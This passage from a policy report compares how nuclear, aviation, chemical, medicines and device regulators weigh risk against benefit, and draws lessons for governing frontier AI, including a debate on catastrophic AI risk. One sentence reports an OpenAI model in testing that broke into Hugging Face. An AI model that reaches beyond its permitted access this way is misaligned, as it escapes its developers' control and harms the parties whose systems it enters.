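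HSE doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument, or as a reason to fall below established good practice. If comparable plants use the system as recognised good practice, HSE starts by expecting this plant to have it or something equally protective. The calculation matters most where good practice doesn't exist yet or is out of date, which is also where the estimates are likely to be weakest.

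This calculation leaves out the value of the chemicals. The "benefit" in an ALARP decision is the harm that a safety measure prevents, so a plant that makes a cancer drug would face the same test as one that makes paint. Google's clause on publishing model weights, by contrast, lets the benefits of the release justify the risk. A developer could use ALARP to decide whether to add another safeguard, but not to justify weaker safeguards on the grounds that a model is useful. Medicines regulators do count the product's own benefits, partly because the patient who takes the risk also stands to gain.

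### Accidents that kill many people

A limit on individual risk can fail to account for accidents that kill many people at once. If 5,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in a million chance of dying in an accident there, each is at the edge of the broadly acceptable band, even if the whole risk comes from one explosion that would kill them all.

Regulators use frequency-fatality curves, or F-N curves, to see this. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents that kill N *or more* people are likely to happen. Consider a plant with three possible accidents:

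| Accident | Deaths | Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year | Yearly frequency of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 | about 1 in 900 |
| Explosion | 60 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.006 | about 1 in 9,000 |
| Toxic cloud | 400 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 | 1 in 100,000 |

The three accidents contribute about equally to expected deaths, so an average would not show how they differ. The last column gives the points on the curve.

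HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The plant in the table passes, because such an accident is expected there about once in 9,000 years. To judge the toxic cloud, HSE has to extend its criterion to larger numbers of deaths, and the result depends on how steeply the permitted frequency falls as deaths increase. If it falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 400 deaths is 1 in 40,000 years and the plant passes. If it falls with the square of the number, as in a criterion that the Netherlands has used, the limit is 1 in 320,000 years and the plant fails. The right slope depends on whether one accident with 400 deaths is worse than 400 accidents with one death each, and by how much, which failure data cannot settle.

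HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000 has an unusually public history. It came from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the studies, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE cautions that the resulting criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

HSE advises against most significant new housing developments near a hazardous site if a resident's yearly risk of death would be above 1 in 100,000, a tenth of its general limit for the public. Refusing permission for new housing costs less than making an existing site safer.

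### America's nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, faced the question "how safe is safe enough?" after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the NRC published in August 2025, traces the two safety goals it adopted in 1986 and has not changed since. The first is that nuclear power should add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby. The second is that its risks to society should be comparable to or lower than those of other viable ways to generate electricity. The second goal counts benefits in a limited way, since the relevant comparison is with coal or gas if society is going to have electricity anyway.

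The NRC supports these goals with two numerical objectives. For people within a mile of a reactor, the risk of prompt death from an accident there should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other causes. Industry guidance for new reactor designs translates these into yearly risks of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

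Fatal reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to measure the risk by counting deaths, so they estimate it with probabilistic risk assessment. They list events that could start an accident and trace what follows from each one as each safety system works or fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators then fail 1 time in 1,000, and operators fail to restore power before the fuel overheats 1 time in 10. The yearly probability that this sequence damages the reactor core is 1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 200,000. Adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that damage the core gives the core damage frequency. Engineers then estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

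The later stages are the most uncertain, so the NRC uses simpler proxies for everyday decisions. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the containment building should fail in no more than 1 in 10 cases of core damage. Capability thresholds serve a similar purpose in AI safety frameworks, but the NRC has modelled how its proxies relate to deaths.

In 1986, the NRC proposed, as a stand-in for its health objectives, that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. It didn't define a large release, and the precise probability was of little use without an agreed description of the harm. Its staff worked on a definition for several years, but concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health objectives. The NRC approved ending the work.

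The NRC has also insisted that its safety goals are goals and not limits. A reactor must legally provide "adequate protection", and the NRC presumes that it does if it complies with the regulations. The goals help the NRC judge whether those regulations are strict enough for reactors in general. In 1990, the NRC decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, had pointed to gaps in the data, accident scenarios that analysts had left out, and the difficulty of quantifying how well people run a plant.

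#### When must an old reactor improve?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can require a change to an existing reactor, even an expensive one, if the change is needed for adequate protection. For improvements beyond that level, the backfit rule requires the NRC to show that the change would bring a "substantial increase" in protection and that this increase justifies the cost.

The NRC treats a cut in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 a year as clearly substantial, and applies more judgement to smaller ones. A reactor that already does better than the NRC's benchmark can't achieve a cut that large, because its total core damage frequency is already smaller than that. So the rule tends to protect owners of safer reactors from further demands.

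This reverses the burden of proof under ALARP. A British operator has to show that a measure costs grossly more than it is worth, while the NRC has to show that a measure is worth its cost. The two systems could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same plant using the same estimates. In the worked example above, where the cost was ten times the benefit, a British regulator could insist on the measure, but the NRC would struggle to justify it as an improvement beyond adequate protection.

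#### Changes in 2026

The NRC is rewriting many of its rules under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump issued in 2025 to speed up reactor development. On 1 July, the NRC (2026) proposed dropping the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA, a close relative of ALARP, obliges operators to keep reducing doses that are already within the legal limits. The limits would stay the same. The NRC argued that ALARA can add cost and complexity without a measurable gain in safety, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, called the principle an "unnecessary ambiguity".

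He has a point about auditability, because an inspector can compare a dose with a limit more easily than decide whether a lower dose was reasonably achievable. But according to the American Institute of Physics' news service, the NRC would keep using a model in which every dose adds some risk of cancer. If that model is right, an operator that stopped looking for cheap reductions below the limit would allow some avoidable cancers. The NRC would replace part of the old duty with a graded approach, which Fortune (2026) described as requiring more rigorous protection as doses approach the limits.

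Public comments on the proposal closed on 31 August. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives February 2027 as the expected date for the final rule. In July, the NRC announced the same target month for a broader overhaul of reactor licensing, which Nieh said would remove "unnecessary conservatism".

Another change, Part 53, is already final. The NRC published it in March 2026 as an optional route to a licence that suits new types of reactor. The law firm Orrick's summary, *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), explains that applicants get more freedom over design in exchange for a stronger analysis of risk. Part 53 also allows reactors in more densely populated areas after an assessment of "societal risk and comparative benefit". The benefits of a particular project can therefore count, but only in deciding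 where to put the reactor. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the rule for still lacking a single, clear standard for "safe enough". The rule refers to the 0.1% health objectives but does not make them binding.

### One failure in a billion flight-hours

Civil aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour looks stricter. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rule for large airliners, a catastrophic failure condition must not result from a single fault and must be "extremely improbable", which the agency interprets as this limit. The FAA kept this standard when it revised the rule in 2024. Less serious failures may happen more often, up to about one in 10 million flight-hours for "hazardous" conditions and one in 100,000 for "major" ones.

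Aviation regulators originally derived their limit on catastrophic failures from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems. This suggested a budget of one serious accident per 10 million flight-hours for all system failures together. Assuming that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, regulators divided the budget by 100 to set the limit for each one.

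The limit applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, would fly 75 million hours. One condition exactly at the limit would cause an expected 0.075 catastrophes in that time, and 100 such conditions would cause 7.5. Manufacturers have to do much better than the limit on most conditions to produce a safe aircraft.

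A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no flight test can confirm the estimate directly. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, multiplying their rates shows that both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one electrical fault can disable both, that result is badly wrong. The FAA separately bans designs in which a single fault could be catastrophic, which gives some protection against this mistake.

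A manufacturer can't get a higher failure rate approved by showing that its aircraft burns less fuel or will serve remote towns. It may ask for an exemption in the public interest, but it must also explain why safety would not suffer. Regulators had already counted the benefits of flying when they accepted the existing accident record as a starting point instead of demanding zero risk.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how such a standard can fail when a hazard's severity is misjudged, before anyone calculates its probability. Boeing rated a false activation of the aircraft's new flight-control software as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. That rating allowed the software to rely on a single sensor. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees, so the company had a large part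 in deciding which standard its software had to meet.

### The operator argues and the regulator may refuse

In a safety case, the operator describes the system, identifies what could go wrong, explains its safeguards, and argues from the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its case.

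Operators of the most dangerous chemical sites submit similar safety reports. The HSE guide *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells inspectors how to judge whether the risks in these reports are as low as reasonably practicable. Under Part 53, American reactor developers also define their own safety case, but the NRC decides whether it is adequate.

This arrangement suits new or unusual technology, because a detailed rulebook written for one kind of reactor can be irrelevant to another, and the designer usually knows more about the dangers than the regulator does. The arrangement also makes the operator state its assumptions, which an inspector can then challenge one at a time.

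The weakness of safety cases is that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to conclude that it is. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. A public review led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A contractor wrote the safety case and there was an independent adviser, but neither seriously tested its conclusion.

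### What makes these decisions auditable

Regulators can compare many estimates with what happened. Reactor cores seldom melt, but pumps, valves and generators fail often enough to give usable failure rates. HSE still warns that a small sample can mislead, that a wide one may include accidents of a different kind, and that old rates may not hold when technology changes. It also does not assume that a risk is absent because there is no evidence of it.

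Failure data help much less when people cause harm on purpose. In 1983, the NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. It intended to keep them very low by other means. AI developers face the same difficulty with deliberate misuse, which is one reason nuclear or aviation limits may not transfer easily to AI.

A regulator with licensing power can also demand evidence and further analysis, refuse approval, or stop the operator. The operator therefore has to persuade someone who doesn't profit from the decision. Some decisions are still hard for outsiders to reproduce, because "gross disproportion" and "substantial increase" leave room for judgement.

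In all three industries, someone other than the operator sets the limit. HSE's limit for multiple deaths followed a decision by ministers, and the NRC's goals went through public drafts and a two-year trial. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the first version of those goals in 1980 and later criticised the NRC's plans for applying them. A government can weaken the institutions that provide such independent criticism. On 1 September 2026, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline listed a rule to rescind the committee's functions, due for publication at the end of that month without the usual proposal stage.

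## How do medicines and device regulators weigh benefit against risk?

Almost every effective medicine harms some of the people who take it, so a regulator that insisted on harmless drugs would approve very few. Medicines regulators therefore count a product's own benefits when they decide whether to accept its risks, which nuclear and aviation regulators mostly avoid doing. They have also spent years working out how to document that judgement.

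### The FDA's five rows

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe and effective. "Safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients and uses on the drug's label. In 2012, Congress told the FDA to adopt a structured framework for this judgement but did not change the legal standard. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes the resulting table, which reviewers fill in for each drug. In each of the first four rows, they record the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in the next.

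| Row | Evidence | Typical uncertainties |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | How the disease progresses, what it does to patients' lives, how often it kills | Patients differ widely, or nobody understands the disease's natural course well |
| Current treatment options | How well existing drugs and other treatments work, and who can't use them | Little information from patients about what they still need |
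| Benefit | Size and duration of the effect in trials, who gained most, whether the measured outcome matters to patients | Sampling error, missing data, whether older or sicker patients would gain as much |
| Risk and risk management | Severity, frequency and reversibility of side effects, potential for misuse, planned warnings or monitoring | Harms too rare for a trial to detect, safeguards that nobody has tried in practice |
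| Conclusion | How the other rows combine into a decision | What remains unknown, and whether more studies could settle it |

The first two rows determine how much risk the FDA will tolerate. It may accept dangerous side effects, and more uncertainty about them, in a drug for a fatal disease with no treatment. It is much stricter about preventive medicines for healthy people. A company can improve a drug's chance of approval by lowering the dose or restricting the label to the patients who benefit most. It also helps if patients can tell quickly whether the drug is working, because those who don't benefit can stop taking it.

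The FDA weighs benefits against risks for the whole group of intended patients. It may refuse a drug that would do more harm than good overall if doctors couldn't identify in advance who would benefit, even if some patients would gladly take it.

The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs, so outsiders can read its reasons. But the framework doesn't assign weights to benefits and risks, so two reviewers can agree on every entry in the first four rows and still disagree on the conclusion. The table would show what they disagreed about, but a reader couldn't calculate how much worse the side effects would have to be to change the decision.

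### How Europe tried to score the balance

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began a project in 2009 to make judgements about benefit and risk more consistent, more transparent and "easier to audit", according to its *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines* (2014). Its researchers interviewed 55 people at six agencies and found that the interviewees disagreed about what "benefit" and "risk" meant. The EMA's assessment reports now separate a drug's favourable effects, its unfavourable effects and the uncertainties about each.

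The project's simplest tool was the effects table, which puts the important results side by side. The European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012) gives an example for vandetanib, a thyroid cancer drug. Patients on the drug typically went 30.5 months before their cancer progressed or they died, compared with 19.3 months on placebo. But 13.4% of them had serious heart-rhythm problems, against 1.0% on placebo, and 10.8% had severe diarrhoea, against 2.0%. According to the last column, the trial was short for a drug that patients may take for years, so more heart problems could appear later.

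Someone still has to decide whether 11 months are worth those side effects. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a way to make that decision with numbers. In 2010 and 2011, researchers from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) tried it at five national agencies on drugs then under review. Groups of four to six people built a model of each drug in a day. The results were confidential, so the EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 3 report* (2011) demonstrates the method with a hypothetical arthritis treatment, Drug X.

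The group first chooses the effects that matter and puts each on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). It then weights the scales by judging how much going from worst to best on one matters compared with doing so on another. For Drug X, one scale ran from 0% to 100% of patients achieving a 70% improvement in symptoms, and another from 3% of patients dying to none. The assessors found these two changes hard to compare but eventually gave them equal weight.

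If the scale for deaths is linear, this judgement implies that preventing one death is worth as much as giving about 33 patients a 70% improvement. The model also counts those patients on two scales for smaller improvements, so the effective number is nearer 16. Readers can judge whether either figure is reasonable, whereas a group that only discussed the evidence might never have noticed that it was trading deaths against improvements at a particular rate.

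Finally, the group adds up the weighted scores. The table shows the totals for the lower dose of Drug X and for placebo, first with the assessors' weight on harms and then with a much higher weight. The separate benefit and safety scores are derived from the report's data and totals. A higher safety score means less harm.

| Option | Benefit | Safety | Total with 43% weight on harms | Total with 80% weight on harms |
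|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 52 | 58 | 55 | 57 |
| Placebo | 27 | 67 | 44 | 59 |

In the first case, the drug's total is 0.57 × 52 + 0.43 × 58, or about 55, well above placebo's. In the second, placebo scores higher, although the medical data are the same. The result reverses when the weight on harms reaches about 74%, because at that weight the drug's 25-point lead on benefit and its 9-point deficit on safety cancel out. A critic would therefore have to give harms nearly three times the weight of benefits to reject the drug.

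The result depends on the measurements as well as the weights. When the researchers shifted the joint damage figures by one standard deviation, improving placebo's and worsening the drug's, placebo came out ahead. This is a harsh test, because the standard deviation measures how much patients differ, not how far off the average is likely to be. But it shows that the joint damage figures most need checking.

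The EMA's researchers recommended full models mainly for contentious or finely balanced cases. Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips (2022), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities*, describe two examples. The maker of Gardasil, a vaccine against human papillomavirus, used a model to support using the vaccine against anal cancer. Vaccination scored 66 and no vaccination 46, and changing the assumptions made little difference. The FDA first used multi-criteria decision analysis for ticagrelor, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. It scored the drug on six outcomes, including heart attacks and fatal bleeds, and approved it for preventing a first heart attack in high-risk patients.

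Chisholm and his co-authors want more regulators to adopt MCDA because anyone can review each step. Phillips led the EMA's project, so he is hardly neutral, but the worked example supports the claim. They also count it as an advantage that the inputs belong to the group and nobody can trace them to a particular person. That is more doubtful, because anonymity may encourage frank discussion but can also hide a dissenting expert. Whoever builds a model also chooses what goes into it, which matters when the builder is the manufacturer, as with Gardasil.

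### When a device maker may cite benefits

Makers of medical devices, from scanners to implants, commonly follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. For an individual risk, the standard makes benefits a last resort. The official guidance, which appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023), and BSI's *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* describe the order of steps:

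1. The company writes down its criteria for an acceptable risk in a risk management plan.
2. It reduces any risk that fails them, preferably through safer design, then through protective measures such as shields and alarms, and finally through warnings and training.
3. It judges the residual risk by the same criteria.
4. If the risk still fails and further control isn't practicable, the company may ask whether the medical benefits outweigh it.
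5. If they don't, the company has to change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it.

A cochlear implant shows why the fourth step exists. Some of its parts are hard to replace surgically and have to work for decades, but the manufacturer can't test them for that long before selling the implant. The manufacturer therefore weighs the remaining risk of failure against the hearing a patient may gain. According to the guidance, the risk sometimes outweighs the benefit.

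The guidance forbids manufacturers from weighing a risk against business or economic advantages. They have to record the result of the benefit-risk comparison, but the guidance only recommends that they record the reasoning.

After dealing with each risk separately, a company must also judge all the residual risks together in relation to the device's benefits, even if every risk met its criteria. The EU's device law is broader still. According to Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, a manufacturer must minimise all known and foreseeable risks, and those risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient or user.

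If Google's clause on publishing model weights followed the ISO sequence, Google would first have to establish that it couldn't practicably reduce the risk further, and then weigh the benefits against the remaining risk without counting its own commercial gain.

However, the sequence is only as strict as the company's criteria. The standard requires objective criteria but doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's summary. A company that set lax criteria would seldom reach the fourth step. For higher-risk devices, the main protection against lax criteria is an outside body that examines the file before the device goes on sale.

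### Aducanumab and its paper trail

In 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, in one of its most disputed decisions. Biogen had stopped two nearly identical trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted failure. In the fuller data, patients on the high dose in one trial, EMERGE, declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, but in the other, ENGAGE, they did no better. About a third of patients on the high dose developed swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms.

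The first two rows of the FDA's framework favoured tolerating more risk. More than six million Americans had Alzheimer's, according to the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), and existing drugs only eased the symptoms. The dispute was about the third row, benefit. In November 2020, the FDA put four questions to a committee of outside experts. BioSpace (2020) and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* reported the votes.

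| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed on its own, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the results, can EMERGE serve as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA's statistician, Tristan Massie, also disagreed with colleagues who favoured the drug. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, he told the committee there was "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another trial.

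The FDA approved aducanumab anyway on 7 June 2021, but by a different route, accelerated approval. This route allows the FDA to approve a drug for its effect on a biological marker if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the FDA then requires a further trial. For aducanumab, the marker was the amount of amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, in patients' brains. The switch changed what counted as evidence of benefit, and the committee's four votes had not covered whether removing plaque was likely to slow patients' decline. That day, the FDA's Billy Dunn wrote to the committee's chair, in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (2021), that the committee's input had been "invaluable", but three of its members resigned in protest.

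Two House committees then spent 18 months investigating. They reviewed more than 500,000 documents from the FDA and Biogen and counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that had opposed the approval. Their main findings were that the FDA had worked too closely with Biogen, failed to document many of their contacts and ignored dissent from its own statisticians, according to Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers. Good Morning America reported that the FDA said it had based its decision on a scientific evaluation of the data, but was already making changes in line with the committees' recommendations.

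The investigators could establish this much because they had the votes, the statistician's objections and many emails. Anyone could see that the FDA had overruled its advisers and on what grounds. But the FDA had not properly recorded at least 66 interactions, according to NeurologyLive, so nobody can fully reconstruct how the agency and the company influenced each other. An AI developer that published a polished rationale but kept no record of the discussions behind it would leave a similar gap.

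The records also didn't prevent the approval, but other institutions limited its effect. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted its coverage of aducanumab. The EMA's medicines committee reviewed the same two trials and recommended refusal. In 2024, Biogen announced that it would abandon the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, which left that benefit unconfirmed.

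### What AI has in common with medicine

Drug trials measure benefits and harms in the same people and compare the results with those of similar people who didn't get the drug. EMERGE could therefore estimate both how much the drug slowed decline and how often brain swelling occurred. An AI developer can run a similar trial on a narrow question, such as whether a model helps novices plan laboratory work. But it can't randomly assign countries to have the model or go without it, and no trial would be large enough to measure the risk of a rare catastrophe.

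A drug also has a defined use. Doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, but the FDA weighs the evidence for the conditions, patients and doses on the label. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable defined use. The invented model from the first section, which finds software flaws, might also tutor children and write contracts, and its developer could cite all those benefits to justify a risk that comes from only one use. The developer could instead offer the flaw-finding ability only to vetted security teams, which would be closer to a prescription, and weigh the risks and benefits of that narrower release.

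The person who takes a medicine usually gets both its benefits and its risks, and can refuse it, whereas victims of a cyberattack didn't choose the risk. Medicines that also affect other people are therefore a better precedent for AI. When the FDA reviews vaccines and other drugs for infectious diseases, it considers transmission to other people. For opioid painkillers, it considers misuse, accidental exposure and overdose, including among people who were never prescribed them. So a regulator can count harm to outsiders and still approve a useful product. Harm from opioids is easier to estimate, however, because hospitals and coroners record overdoses every day, while AI developers have to estimate harm from attacks that may never have happened.

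Finally, the regulator, rather than the manufacturer, decides whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA isn't entirely independent of industry, since company fees fund much of its drug review, and its review of aducanumab showed how closely it can work with a manufacturer. But unlike an AI company that judges its own model, the FDA doesn't earn more when the product sells well.

### Would an FDA for AI work?

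In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that could keep some of the most dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown they were safe and effective. The idea gained attention in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deployed AI widely. Later that year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended in *Safe before sale* requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to satisfy a regulator at set points before release.

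Under these proposals, the company would no longer make the decision. Developers would have to prove a benefit only if the regulator also examined effectiveness, and Altman's proposed licence covered only safety standards. Requiring proof of benefit makes sense for medicines because patients often can't tell whether a drug is helping them. Programmers can usually judge whether an AI model writes good code. But a regulator can't learn much from their satisfaction about whether the model's value to society justifies a risk to people who never use it, so someone would still have to estimate that.

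Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They argued that governments would find it harder to stop unlicensed developers as the cost of building a given model fell, and that licences would concentrate power in a few companies. The first objection is weaker for a regime that covers only the most expensive new models, but cheaper models tend to gain the same abilities later. The second is also a familiar problem with medicines, since large companies can afford long trials more easily than small ones.

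Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in more detail in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) and doubted that simply copying the FDA's approach would work. The FDA approves a specific product, while a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or pass it to other companies that build on it. It is unclear which of these changes would need a new approval. Regulators also know too little about some AI harms to put probabilities on them. Carpenter and Ezell didn't rule out approval regulation, but thought governments should first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

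The timing of approval also matters. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was still in testing, so a check before public release would have come too late. The FDA partly addresses this problem for drugs by generally requiring companies to get its clearance before giving a new drug to people, even in a trial. An equivalent for AI would have to cover training and internal use, when a developer knows least about what its model can do and has almost no evidence of its benefits.

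## Should benefits ever offset a catastrophic risk?

A regulator can approve a drug that will kill a few patients, because patients choose whether to take it and the regulator can withdraw it if too many die. An AI catastrophe could kill people who had never used the model, and nobody could undo it. Some people conclude that no benefit can justify such a risk. Others point out that giving up the benefits would also lead to deaths. AI companies increasingly argue that a developer achieves little by holding back if its rivals go ahead.

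### A limit that benefits can't raise

One argument for an absolute limit is that nobody can repair the damage if a developer releases a model that causes a global catastrophe, whereas holding back a safe model only delays its benefits by a few years. Waiting also gives researchers time to learn how large the risk is, and a simple comparison of expected benefit with expected harm leaves out the value of that knowledge.

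The case also rests on consent. A patient who accepts a 1% chance of dying in surgery is risking her own life, but a developer that accepts a 1% chance of killing everyone is risking the lives of more than eight billion people, almost none of whom have agreed to it.

Some people inside the companies think the danger is greater than that. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One of them, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. This is one researcher's estimate for AI as a whole,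 not for Anthropic's models. Spread over ten years, it comes to about 1% a year, a hundred times the upper limit Britain's HSE uses for the risk to a member of the public.

Some evidence suggests that people hold involuntary risks to a stricter standard than voluntary ones. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the deaths per hour of exposure to different activities with their benefits, measured by what people spent on them or earned from them. He concluded that the public accepted risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits, such as electricity supply. He also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

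Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues challenged this method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Starr had inferred which risks people find acceptable from the risks they put up with, but people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. Fischhoff's team asked 76 people in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought many existing risks were too high and wanted stricter standards for involuntary risks, and also for risks that were new, poorly understood or beyond the control of the people exposed. Slovic and his co-authors later suggested that people may object to many involuntary risks mainly because those risks could kill many people at once.

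An AI catastrophe has all of these features, so Starr and his critics would both support a very strict standard. If the critics are right, consent wouldn't remove the objection, because a population that voted for AI would still face a new and potentially catastrophic danger. But neither study gives a number for the limit, and in both, people tolerated more risk for a greater benefit. This is evidence against a limit that ignores benefits, at least as a description of what people want.

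An absolute limit on a model's risk can also block a release that would lower the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose pandemics carry a 0.5% yearly chance of a global catastrophe, and a model would halve this by speeding up vaccines but add a 0.1% risk of its own. A limit of 0.05% on the model's risk would forbid the release, although the total risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.35%. Supporters of a limit could make an exception for benefits that reduce the chance of catastrophe, which would include faster vaccines but not cheaper software. But a company could easily exploit this exception, since almost any capable model might help to prevent some disaster.

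### The cost of refusing

The argument for full balancing is that deaths from a missing cure are as real as deaths from an accident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a rule that ignores benefits could lead to millions of deaths that no one has to account for.

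The economist Charles Jones worked out what such a balance implies in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, society uses advanced AI for T years and then stops. Each year, AI raises consumption by a rate g but has a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses T to maximise

expected welfare = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The first part is the chance of surviving T years. The second is the welfare, u, that people get from their consumption, which starts at c₀ and grows at rate g. The best policy is to continue as long as

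g > δ × v(c),

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone, the first year brings a gain of 10% and a loss worth 1% × 6 = 6%, so society should start. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and society shouldn't start at all.

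As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. Society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare if γ is 1, and half as much as the previous doubling if γ is 2. Economists commonly use values between 1 and 3.

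| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

So if two people agree on every fact about AI but disagree about how much good extra wealth does, one could accept a one-in-three chance of extinction while the other refuses any chance above 2%.

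Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does, because curvature doesn't reduce their value in the same way. Suppose people discount future welfare by 1% a year for impatience and by another 1% for their chance of dying from ordinary causes. A constant stream of welfare is then worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 times its yearly value. If AI halved ordinary mortality, the stream would be worth 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 times its yearly value. For that gain alone, people should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%. If AI also raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, the limit would be between 25% and 30% for a γ of 2 or 3. With faster growth but no gain in life expectancy, the limit would be only about 5% for a γ of 2 and 2% for a γ of 3.

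Hubinger's 10% estimate falls between these figures. With a γ of 2, someone who believed that estimate should reject an AI that only made people rich but accept one that also doubled their life expectancy.

These results count only the welfare of people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. The simple model also assumes a constant yearly risk, so in the model society gains nothing by waiting for safer AI. In practice, developers usually have to decide whether to delay, and weighing benefits against risks can favour delay.

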